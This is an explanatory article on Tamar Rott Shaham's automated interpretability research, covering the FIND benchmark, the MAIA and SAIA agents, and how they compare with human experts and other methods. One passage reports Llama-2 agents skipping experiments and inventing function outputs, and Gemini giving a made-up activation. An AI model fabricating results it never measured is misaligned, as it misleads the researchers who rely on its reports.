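# Tamar Rott Shaham and MAIA, an agent that automates interpretability experiments

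## Rott Shaham's path to interpretability and the FIND benchmark

Tamar Rott Shaham is a computer scientist who builds AI agents that study other neural networks. She works in automated interpretability, which uses AI models to help explain what trained neural networks compute internally. She is best known for MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (2024), a program that forms a hypothesis about a piece of an image-recognition network, runs experiments to test it and writes a description. Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann were equal first authors on the MAIA paper, which they wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Jacob Andreas, Antonio Torralba and others.

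Rott Shaham's early research was on images. She earned her first degree (2015) and her doctorate (2022) at the Technion in Israel, where Tomer Michaeli supervised her. With Michaeli and Tali Dekel, she created SinGAN, an image generator that trains on a single picture, while most generators need thousands. SinGAN learns the statistics of small patches of the picture at several scales and produces new images with similar textures and structure. The SinGAN paper won the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision, in 2019.

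In September 2022 Rott Shaham joined Torralba's group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) as a postdoctoral fellow and shifted her research to explaining models. Besides her work on agents, she studied how fine-tuning changes a language model with Nikhil Prakash, David Bau and others. They found that, in the case they examined, fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms instead of adding new ones. The Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel has since recruited her to its Department of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics. According to the institute's *Getting into the "mind" of the machine* (2025), she was to arrive on campus in the fall of 2026.

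### Neurons and their labels

A neural network is made up of many simple components called neurons, or units. Each neuron takes in numbers from the input or from other neurons and returns a number called its activation. Training adjusts the network until its final answers are good, and what any one neuron responds to is a by-product. In an image network, one neuron might respond strongly to dogs' faces, and another to two things with no evident connection. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large dataset through the network, collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly (its exemplars), and look for what they have in common.

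Researchers at MIT CSAIL and their collaborators published MILAN in 2022, with Evan Hernandez as first author. It automates the description of neurons in image networks. MILAN takes a neuron's exemplars, keeps only the regions of each picture where the neuron was active, and searches for a phrase that fits those regions well but would fit arbitrary regions badly. Formally, it looks for the description *d* that maximises log p(*d* | *E*) − λ log p(*d*), where *E* is the set of exemplar regions and λ sets the penalty on phrases that are likely for any picture. Without the second term, the search would drift towards labels like "objects", which are usually correct but too general to be of much use.

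OpenAI did something similar for text a year later. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation at each word or word fragment, and asked for a short explanation. They then had GPT-4 use the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a set of passages, without seeing the real ones, and measured how well the two correlated. They did this for all of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model.

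In their basic form, both methods use one-shot labelling, in which a model describes the neuron in a single pass from data fixed in advance, without further experiments. If every exemplar shows a dog on grass, neither method can show whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass.

Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations more rigorously in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether a neuron activates on all the inputs its explanation covers and on no others. They also checked whether the neuron causally affects how the model handles the concept, by replacing its activation with one from a different input and observing the effect on the model's output. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or none of the causal effect that the explanations implied.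 A label can therefore match a neuron's strongest activations and still poorly describe what the neuron does in the model.

### Functions with known answers

Such disputes are hard to settle on a real network because there is no ground truth, meaning a known correct description to check a label against. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description) by building the components themselves. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, with Schwettmann and Rott Shaham as equal first authors. Earlier tests of this kind were tiny; OpenAI's neuron study included 19 artificial puzzles. FIND has 2,275 functions, each of which takes an input and returns an output, as a neuron does. An explainer can run a function on any input but cannot read its code.

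A thousand of the functions take numbers. They are ordinary formulas such as straight lines, sine waves and square roots, with randomly chosen scales and shifts, and several complications make them harder to recover:

- **Composition.** In 15% of the numeric functions, two formulas are added or multiplied together.
- **Noise.** Another feature, also at 15%, is a random amount on top of each output, so that the same input can give different answers.
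- **Corruption.** Part of the range returns random values close to the function's average in place of the correct ones. A bounded interval of this kind is between 5 and 20 units long, while the explainer can test anything from −128 to 128. One that samples every 25th number can step right over it.
- **Approximation.** A small neural network, trained to imitate the formula, stands in for the formula itself.

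Another thousand functions take strings of letters. They reverse a word, capitalise it or replace one letter with another, and 70% of them chain operations. For example, reversing "apple" and then changing *a* to *b* gives "elppb".

The remaining 275 functions take words as input and most closely resemble what researchers find in language models. Vicuna-13B, an open language model, stands in for the component. For 140 of these functions, Vicuna is instructed to answer 1 if a word relates to a given concept, such as road transport or Greek mythology, and 0 if not. The function returns p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the answers 0 and 1. Another 60 functions respond to either of two concepts, as some real neurons do. The last 75 return a fact about the input, such as a country's capital or a gemstone's colour. Two-thirds of these have a corrupted subdomain.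 For example, a function might return the capital of any country outside South America, but "undefined" for South American countries.

Because the word modules rely on Vicuna, their ground truth is only as accurate as Vicuna's performance. Schwettmann and colleagues checked this with ten human-chosen words for each concept. Related words scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words 0.08, a clear separation overall, but results varied by concept. Words related to hiking averaged only 0.38. For one abstract concept, the relationship of an element to its class, even unrelated words averaged 0.71. In cases like this, the ground truth describes what Vicuna was instructed to do better than what it actually did.

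### How FIND marks an answer

For numeric functions, the explainer has to write code that reproduces the function. If *f* is the true function and *g* is the explainer's version, the error is E[(*f*(x) − *g*(x))²] / E[*f*(x)²], with x ranging from −128 to 128. This is the average squared difference between the two outputs divided by the average squared true output. An error below 0.1 counts as success. For string functions, the code has to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs.

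A second language model tests the descriptions written in plain language. It receives the explainer's description and three input-output pairs, one from the true function and two from other functions of the same type, and has to pick the pair that fits the description. For "maps countries to capitals", the right choice would be Germany and Berlin, rather than Germany and Europe or ruby and red. For concept modules, the model chooses among three single words instead of pairs. Each function gets ten rounds, and random guessing would score about 0.33.

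The team fine-tuned a version of Vicuna as the judge instead of asking a model to compare the description directly with the correct one. Direct comparison would have been simpler, but GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer. Given correct descriptions, the fine-tuned judge chose the right pair at least 95% of the time in every category. On a sample of the word modules, its scores had rank correlations of about 0.9 with those of human judges.

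A description that misses an exception can still score well on this test, because only two of the ten rounds for a corrupted fact come from the corrupted part. The agent based on GPT-4 almost never found the corruption in these modules, yet its descriptions of them scored slightly higher than its descriptions of the clean versions.

### The agent at work

Alongside the benchmark, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent, an explainer that collects its own data. It was an off-the-shelf language model with a prompt and a single command for calling the function. The model chose inputs, read the outputs, used them to choose more inputs, and stopped when it had written a description of the function.

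In one published run, GPT-4 tested a module whose concept was road transport. It began with six everyday words. Cat, dog, fish, tree and house all scored close to zero, and car scored 0.98. In its second call, GPT-4 tried four words for emotions, which also scored close to zero, along with bicycle (0.41) and airplane (0.001). It then proposed that the module responded to transport, and tested this with a mixture of vehicles, ways of moving and unrelated words. Bus scored 0.98, train 0.13 and boat 0.0004, while walking and running stayed near zero. GPT-4 narrowed its hypothesis to ground vehicles, and in a last call compared motorcycle (0.95) and scooter (0.54) with helicopter (0.001), submarine (0.001) and spaceship. It then described the module as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

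This is a good answer after testing 25 words, and GPT-4 ordered the tests sensibly, using each call to rule out something the previous one had left open. But the answer is slightly off. A train is a ground vehicle, and its score of 0.13 was a clue that the function responds to road transport rather than ground transport in general. GPT-4 did not follow up on that clue. It also didn't try a word like "highway" or "traffic", so it never tested its claim that the function responds to vehicles in particular.

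In a numeric run, GPT-4 showed a different weakness. It designed the experiment well but misread the results. The true function was a smooth step, which stays at 9.7 for low inputs and drops to 0.7 at around x = 6. GPT-4 sampled widely, saw that the two ends differed, and then requested every whole number from −50 to 50 to locate the drop. The outputs were 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but GPT-4 placed the drop between −6 and 0 and wrote code to match. Under the formula above, the code has an error of roughly 0.04, below the threshold of 0.1, because the mistake affects only a dozen or so units of a range 256 units long. Code can therefore pass on the numeric functions even when it is wrong about the feature that makes a function interesting.

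### What GPT-4 scored in 2023

With GPT-4 as its backbone, the agent had a success rate of 0.33 on numeric functions and 0.23 on string functions when it had to write code. Its plain-language descriptions of the string functions scored higher, at 0.82, partly because that test was more forgiving. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

The team compared three set-ups for the word modules. In the first, the agent worked alone. In the second, which imitated MILAN, the model received the function's outputs for ten words chosen in advance and had to describe the function from those. In the third, the agent started with the same ten words and could then run its own experiments.

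| Backbone and task | Agent alone | One-shot labelling | Agent given exemplars first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-70b, concepts | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, facts | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, facts | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b, facts | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Llama-2, Meta's open model, scored low because it often skipped the experiments and made up the outputs. In one run on a module for journalism, the smaller version reported 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car" without calling the function, and concluded that the concept was physical objects.

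GPT-4's result on concepts is more surprising, because the agent could run any experiment but did much worse than a single pass over ten fixed words. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to narrow search. Language models tended to start with simple words such as apple, dog and car. That works for road transport, where "car" was among the first six guesses, but fails for arachnids or the *New York Times*, because every common word scores near zero and the agent has no basis for a hypothesis.

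The fixed words removed this difficulty. Two of the ten came from the human-written list of words related to the concept, and the other eight were unrelated, so the model only had to see which two scored high and name what they shared. This gave one-shot labelling a large advantage, so its better result is stronger evidence that good starting data helps than that skipping experiments does. When GPT-4 started with those words, further experiments left its score on concepts at 0.89 but raised its score on facts from 0.74 to 0.92. A pair like Peru and Lima fits several rules, and trying more inputs helps distinguish between them.

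These scores show what models from 2023 could do with one command and a short prompt, not how a current model would perform. Even when it was new, FIND could not address Huang and colleagues' objection about causal effect, because its functions are not part of a larger network. Its creators regarded it as a test of necessary skills and held that the real measure of an explainer is whether it produces useful findings about real models.

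The diagnosis that agents searched too narrowly shaped the work that followed. An agent that fails because it cannot think of the right inputs needs better ways to get them, so Schwettmann and colleagues proposed giving agents many tools, including one to compute exemplars and another to synthesize new examples. MAIA, which followed in 2024, had tools for both and applied them to neurons in real vision networks.

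## How MAIA describes neurons, and how it compares with human experts

MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave the model a library of tools for finding, generating and editing images. GPT-4V receives the library's documentation and a description of the task, but no special training for interpretability.

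MAIA works by writing short Python programs. Its software runs each program and returns the resulting numbers and pictures to GPT-4V, which uses them to write the next one. The programs draw on two classes, or bundles of related functions. The `System` class gives access to the neuron under study. It takes a list of images and returns the neuron's activation for each, along with a copy of the image that darkens everything except the regions where the neuron was most active. The `Tools` class holds the equipment for experiments:

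- `dataset_exemplars` runs the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through the network and returns the 15 that activate the neuron most strongly.
- `text2image` generates pictures from MAIA's own prompts, using the image generator Stable Diffusion.
- `edit_images` generates a picture and then changes something in it, for example by replacing a dog with a cat. It uses an editing model called InstructPix2Pix.
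- `describe_images` and `summarize_images` pass pictures to a fresh instance of GPT-4V that has not seen MAIA's hypotheses. An instance that had already proposed "dogs" might be too quick to describe a patch of fur as a dog.
- `log_experiment` stores results. MAIA chooses what to log, and it cannot consult unlogged results later.

MAIA often chose to begin with the exemplar tool.

### One neuron, step by step

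MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA's work on one neuron. The neuron's exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks, so the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. A one-shot method would have to choose among these explanations at this point. MAIA generated and edited pictures to test each explanation separately. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's activation.

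Rott Shaham compared this to "a real scientific experiment" because it isolates the cause of the neuron's activity. It doesn't answer Huang and colleagues' other question, which is how the neuron affects the network's output.

The prompt instructs MAIA to keep a numbered list of general and specific hypotheses, update it after each experiment, and continue until it has proved or disproved every one. MAIA should then write a longer description and a short label, such as "wheels on cars". If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, MAIA should list them all, joined by "OR".

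### Testing a label on new images

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. ResNet-152 sorts photographs into categories, DINO learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. The neurons ranged from early layers, which tend to respond to colours and textures, to late layers, which tend to respond to whole objects.

Real neurons have no ground truth, so the team used predictive evaluation, which tests whether a description predicts the neuron's response to new images. It has four steps:

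1. GPT-4 reads a description, such as "intricate masks", and writes seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron ("a Venetian mask") and seven for neutral pictures ("a red bus").
2. The prompts from all the competing descriptions go into one pool. With descriptions from MILAN, MAIA and human researchers, that makes 42 prompts per neuron.
3. For each description, another instance of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
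4. The image generator DALL-E 3 turns these prompts into pictures, and the team measures the neuron's activation on them.

If a description is good, the neuron should respond strongly on average to its positive pictures and weakly to its neutral ones. Pooling the methods' prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, and one method labels it just "trains". If another method has contributed a dog prompt, GPT-4 may pick it as a neutral prompt for "trains", and the neuron's strong response to the dog picture will count against the label. But if every method misses the dogs, the pool may contain no dog prompt, and the error will go unnoticed. The scores are therefore better for ranking methods than for judging the accuracy of any one method.

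The paper's appendix also has results for *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a stronger one-shot method than MILAN. *CLIP-Dissect* uses CLIP to label neurons in other networks without any human-labelled examples. The appendix table gives average activations on positive and neutral pictures for all 100 neurons in each network.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.37 / 1.14 | 3.50 / 1.33 |
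| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 1.93 / −0.22 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 3.41 / 1.75 |

The paper gives MAIA's neutral average on DINO as 0.54, but its layer-by-layer results average −0.22, so this section uses −0.22.

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, with most of its lead coming from later layers. In the last ResNet block, MAIA's positive pictures averaged 7.10 and MILAN's averaged 5.41, while in the first layer the two averages were almost equal. MAIA's advantage over CLIP-Dissect is much less clear. MAIA did much better on DINO, but on ResNet and CLIP its positive averages were only slightly higher, and CLIP-Dissect had a wider gap between positive and neutral pictures.

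### MAIA and eight researchers

The team recruited eight interpretability researchers for the human comparison. They received the same prompt as MAIA, wrote programs with the same tools and labelled a quarter of the neurons, about 25 per network. They typically used seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 on difficult ones. Only one person labelled each neuron, so the human score reflects individual attempts rather than a consensus.

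A fair comparison would use MAIA's scores on the same quarter, which the paper reports in its tests of different tools. A separate experiment measured how useful the descriptions were to people. Crowdworkers read a description, looked at four sets of four ImageNet images, and tried to pick the set that strongly activated the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | Positive activation, MAIA | Positive activation, humans | Correct choices, MILAN | Correct choices, MAIA | Correct choices, humans |
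|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.56 | 4.15 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| DINO | 1.98 | 1.97 | 48% | 67% | 81% |
| CLIP | 3.62 | 3.29 | 57% | 65% | 70% |

Measured by activation, humans did better on ResNet, MAIA did better on CLIP, and the two tied on DINO. The tie is doubtful, though, because the printed human average for DINO, 1.97, doesn't match the averages for its layers. Humans labelled a quarter of each layer, so the layer averages imply an overall average of about 2.75. If the layer results are right, humans were clearly ahead on DINO too.

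Crowdworkers also did better with human descriptions than with MAIA's on all three networks, by 14 percentage points on DINO. Each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so the small difference on CLIP could be chance. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA as often on a par with experts. Their combined results support that for CLIP, but the experts were probably better on ResNet and DINO.

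### Neurons with known answers

The team also built 85 synthetic neurons, extending FIND's approach to images. Each one combines two existing models. Grounded DINO, an object detector unrelated to the DINO network above, looks for whatever matches a text description, and SAM traces its outline. The synthetic neuron returns the outlined region and the detector's confidence, which serves as its activation.

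Some of these neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two, such as trucks or trains, and a third group responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts came from human descriptions of real neurons. The design cannot reproduce some real neurons, such as those that respond to edges or to the spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels, because the detector cannot pick these features out from a text description.

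Ten crowdworkers compared each pair of descriptions and chose the one closer to the correct answer. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and human descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. They chose MAIA's descriptions over the human researchers' 53% of the time, which the paper calls a slight preference.

That 53% is too close to even to show a preference. Humans labelled a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21, so ten judges would have cast about 210 votes. The standard error is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 210), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 60%. The true interval is probably wider, because votes on the same neuron are not independent. The paper's reported margin of 0.1 points is far too small for this number of votes. As far as the test can show, MAIA and the researchers performed about equally well on these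 simple concepts.

### What the tools add, and where they fail

To find out which tools mattered, Rott Shaham and colleagues removed or replaced some of them and repeated the predictive evaluation on the human-labelled neurons.

| Network | Exemplars only | Standard MAIA (Stable Diffusion) | MAIA with DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

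Generating images helped a lot on CLIP and somewhat on DINO, but made almost no difference on ResNet. The team reports that a version with generated images but no exemplars also did worse than the full system. Combining exemplars with further tests had also worked best for GPT-4 on FIND.

Switching to DALL-E 3, a better image generator, raised the scores on ResNet and CLIP substantially. The team concluded that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. But part of the gain may have come from using DALL-E 3 to produce the test pictures too, since this version of MAIA had already worked with images from the same source.

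The standard image tools caused errors. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion did poorly on requests like a flagpole without a flag. If MAIA asks for a picture without a bow tie and the bow tie stays, it can draw the wrong conclusion from a well-designed experiment. The team therefore told MAIA to request replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

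Other failures came from MAIA's reasoning. When a generated picture activated a neuron more strongly than any of the exemplars, MAIA sometimes based its conclusion on that picture alone. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron very strongly, stopped experimenting and wrote a label that was much too specific. This is a form of confirmation bias, which MAIA's successor SAIA tries to reduce by having the agent review its own conclusions.

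MAIA's instructions may have made this worse. They tell it to update its hypotheses only when new images produce higher activations than earlier ones. But a weak response can be just as informative, because it can show that a hypothesis is wrong.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper underlying model, and compared it with four one-shot methods. They used 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

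Their test covered a neuron's whole range of activity, including its weaker responses. For each description, they estimated the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across ImageNet's validation images:

ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

Here aᵢ is the activation on image *i*, cᵢ is the probability that the image shows the concept, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each. A description scores poorly if it covers only the strongest activations, or if it also fits many images that leave the neuron inactive.

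Having people check every image would have cost about $600 per description. The researchers instead selected 90 images for each description, favouring those likely to affect the result most, and corrected for the uneven selection. Even with two crowdworkers checking each image, this reduced the cost to 72 cents per description.

MAIA came third of five methods, with an average correlation of 0.125, though it came last on ResNet-50. Linear Explanations, which chooses the concept that best fits the full range of a neuron's activations, came first with 0.195, and CLIP-Dissect was second with 0.160. INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect scored nearly the same as MAIA, with 0.122 and 0.120.

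Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on large language models did poorly because their labels are often too specific and vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. The comparison also put MAIA at a disadvantage, because MAIA is prompted to find what activates a neuron most, while the test measures how well a label fits all of the neuron's activity. Members of Oikarinen's research group had created three of the five methods, including the top two. Still, CLIP-Dissect had come close to MAIA in Rott Shaham and colleagues' own results on ResNet and CLIP, so the new test alone doesn't explain its strong showing.

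MAIA also outscored MILAN in the researchers' preliminary automated test. It scored 0.140 against MILAN's 0.092 on ResNet-50, and 0.150 against 0.019 on the vision transformer, although they had to adapt MILAN to work with the transformer.

MAIA was also expensive and somewhat unreliable. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer. These figures include rerunning MAIA on roughly 10 and 20 neurons respectively, because the first run produced no description. At that rate, labelling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,300. CLIP-Dissect can label every neuron in five layers of the same network in four minutes.

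Oikarinen and colleagues tried to cut the cost with three open models, the largest with 19 billion parameters, but none worked as a backbone. The models wrote code that would not run, lost track of the images in long prompts and could take only one image at a time. Rott Shaham and colleagues had similar problems with LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. After an experiment with a picture of a dog on grass, Gemini's output described a cat and gave a made-up activation for it. All of these are small or early models, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models could do.

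At a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, an agent that builds on MAIA's idea and also has tools for selecting, generating and editing images. In *LINE* (2026), Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues criticised both agents as complex and hard to interpret, and proposed a simpler loop.

LINE starts with ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, takes their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that might cover the best three, and LINE returns whichever concept scored highest. For one neuron, the starting label was "pool table", but "weightlifting" produced a stronger response, and the language model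 then proposed "physical exercise" as the general concept.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE by generating new pictures from each label and measuring how often they activated the neuron more strongly than control images did. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ResNet-50, LINE scored 0.97, INVERT 0.88, CLIP-Dissect 0.87 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.85. The test somewhat favours LINE, which chooses its labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron. On correlation with real images, LINE led on four of the six networks tested and Describe-and-Dissect led on the other two.

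These results show that repeated testing can improve labels even with a small language model and one image tool. The main comparison leaves out MAIA, so it does not show whether MAIA's extra tools would produce better labels than this simpler loop. Rott Shaham and colleagues had argued in 2024 that labelling neurons uses only part of what MAIA can do, and that its flexibility matters more when auditing a model, where a one-shot label is not enough.

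## Finding spurious features and biases with MAIA and SAIA

One common reason image classifiers fail is that they rely on a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can learn to look for grass and may then miss a cow on a beach. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether MAIA could find and remove such features in a network whose weakness they already knew.

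### Four dog breeds and their backgrounds

The test used Spawrious, a dataset of artificial pictures that Lynch and colleagues published in 2023. The pictures show four breeds of dog against backgrounds such as snow, jungle, desert and beach. Each breed tends to appear against one kind of background in the training pictures, but the pairings change in the test pictures, so a network that relies on the background makes mistakes.

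The team trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on 22,810 of these pictures and set aside another 2,534 with the same pairings for validation. The network's final layer has 512 neurons, some of which may respond to the dog and others to the scenery. The team then tried to keep only the neurons that respond to the dog:

1. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the breed from a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. L1 regularization adds a penalty of λ Σ |wᵢ| to the error that the fit minimises, where the wᵢ are the weights. This pushes many weights to exactly zero. The team adjusted λ until 50 neurons had non-zero weights.
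2. MAIA examined each of the 50 neurons separately. It saw the validation pictures that activated the neuron most, ran experiments, and classified the neuron as either selective for one breed or spurious. It kept 22.
3. The team fitted a new logistic regression to those 22 neurons, without the penalty, using the same validation pictures.

MAIA's prompt described the kind of images the network was trained on and defined "selective" and "spurious", but did not name the spurious feature. MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in different surroundings. When a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, MAIA tested whether the background was responsible.

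| Neurons used | Number | Balanced data? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| L1 selection | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| L1 selection | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| Choice based on MILAN | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| Choice based on MILAN's method with GPT-4V | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| L1 selection | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
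| L1 selection | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

MAIA's choice raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the original network. Using fewer neurons does not explain the gain alone, since 100 random sets of 22 averaged 0.705, slightly below the original network. L1 selection, which picks the 22 neurons that best predict the breed, is a stronger comparison and scored 0.757. But it selects them using pictures in which the background also predicts the breed, so it does not exclude background neurons.

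The two MILAN rows test whether MAIA's experiments were necessary, since MILAN's method relies on exemplars alone. With GPT-4V, which is also MAIA's backbone, this method did no better than a random choice. The original MILAN, an older and more specialised model, did much better, at 0.786. The gap of almost ten points between two one-shot methods suggests that accuracy can depend heavily on which neurons are in a small set. MAIA's 0.837 also comes from a single set, so it is less certain than it looks.

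For the last two rows, the team fitted the regression to 320 pictures in which breed and background were balanced. With 22 neurons, the regression beat MAIA by about three points. Anyone who knows the spurious feature and can collect a few hundred balanced pictures can therefore do better without an agent. MAIA's method is more useful when the spurious feature is unknown.

This is one experiment on one small network, using a synthetic dataset in a setting labelled "easy". The dataset also suited MAIA's tools, because MAIA generated its test pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the network had learned from Spawrious pictures made with version 1.4. The two sets probably looked much alike, so real photographs would be a harder test.

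### MAIA's search for biases

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for biases in ResNet-152 as a whole. They connected MAIA's `System` class to one of the network's outputs, so that MAIA received the probability of an ImageNet category instead of a neuron's activation. They prompted MAIA to look for settings in which pictures of that category get lower probabilities, or for signs that the network prefers one subset of the category.

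MAIA generated pictures for each category and compared their scores. For "flagpole", the network responded in much the same way to all the pictures, so MAIA found no preference. The network may still have a bias about flagpoles that those pictures didn't reveal, and the paper warns that a lack of evidence from MAIA doesn't show that there is no bias.

The search was exploratory. The team did not know the correct answers and did not score MAIA's accuracy. They note that MAIA found only broad kinds of failure. The search shows that MAIA can take on the task, but not how often its findings are right.

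### SAIA checks its own conclusions

A later agent, SAIA (the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), addressed both this lack of a score and MAIA's tendency to settle on a conclusion too early. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, with Christy Li as first author and Rott Shaham as last author.

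SAIA looks for visual attributes, such as an object's colour or surroundings, that affect how strongly a model recognises the object. It works with any vision model that scores images. It does not examine the model's neurons, so it can report that a model relies on a background but not where in the network this happens.

SAIA begins much as MAIA does, with similar tools and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone. The new part, self-reflection, starts once the agent has reached a conclusion:

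1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes 10 prompts for pictures that should score high and 10 for pictures that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first 10 have the attribute that SAIA has identified.
2. An image generator makes the pictures, and the model under study scores them.
3. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, SAIA stops and returns its conclusion.
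4. If not, SAIA receives the pictures and scores, along with 10 real images that score highly, and uses them to form new hypotheses. Its instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier to abandon.

SAIA can repeat this for up to 10 rounds, though it usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3 and take 10 to 20 minutes each. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

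A poster by Li and colleagues shows the process on a model that detects suits. SAIA first concluded that the model relied on corporate settings. When it tested this conclusion, some pictures with corporate settings scored low and some without them scored high, so SAIA went back to experimenting. It tried different camera angles, then compared men with women, and concluded that the model relied on a man wearing the suit. In the examples shown from the second test, pictures expected to score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and pictures expected to score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17. The researchers had built this bias into the model, so the second conclusion was correct.

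### A benchmark of planted biases

The suit detector is one of 130 models that Li and colleagues built to test SAIA. They planted 18 kinds of reliance across the models, so SAIA's findings can be checked against known answers, as with FIND's functions and MAIA's synthetic neurons. Some models respond more strongly to objects of a certain colour or material, such as red buses or ceramic vases. Others respond more strongly when the object is in a certain setting or state, such as a bird on a beach or an open umbrella, or when the person with it is of a certain age or gender. Thirty models reverse a common association, for example by responding more strongly to suits on women.

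Each model combines two existing ones. An object detector, Grounding DINO, returns a score *O*(x) for image x, and a second model checks whether the attribute is present. The final score *C*(x) is:

- *C*(x) = *O*(x) if the object and the attribute are both present;
- *C*(x) = (1 − α) *O*(x) if the object is present without the attribute;
- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is absent.

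The constant α sets how strong the reliance is. If the detector gives a bird a score of 0.8 and the bird is not on a beach, the final score is 0.4 at α = 0.5 and 0.08 at α = 0.9.

The formula above comes from the poster by Li and colleagues. The paper's main text instead describes α itself as the multiplier, which contradicts its statement that a higher α means stronger reliance. The paper's appendix mostly supports the poster's formula, since accuracy falls as α rises, although one line mislabels α = 1 as "no discount".

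### How much self-reflection helps

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a one-shot method modelled on MILAN and with a MAIA-style agent that does not check its conclusions. The MAIA-style agent used the same tools and backbone language model as SAIA, so any difference between their results cannot be due to a newer model.

Their main measure was a predictiveness score. For each explanation, they generated 10 pictures that should score high and 10 that should score low, and counted how many of the 20 scored as predicted. SAIA beat both alternatives at α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. Its average score also rose over successive rounds, approaching that of the correct descriptions.

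This measure favours SAIA, which revises its answer until it passes a very similar check. A third comparison partly addresses this concern. The researchers ran 10 MAIA-style agents on each model and kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness score, the same score used for grading. SAIA still did better, so learning from failed predictions seems to help more than making extra attempts.

But an explanation can predict scores well without identifying the planted attribute, by naming something that usually appears alongside it. A separate test addressed this by having GPT-4 choose which of two explanations, one from SAIA and one from a competitor, was closer in meaning to the correct description. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's explanation 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor. The preference was weaker at α = 0.5.

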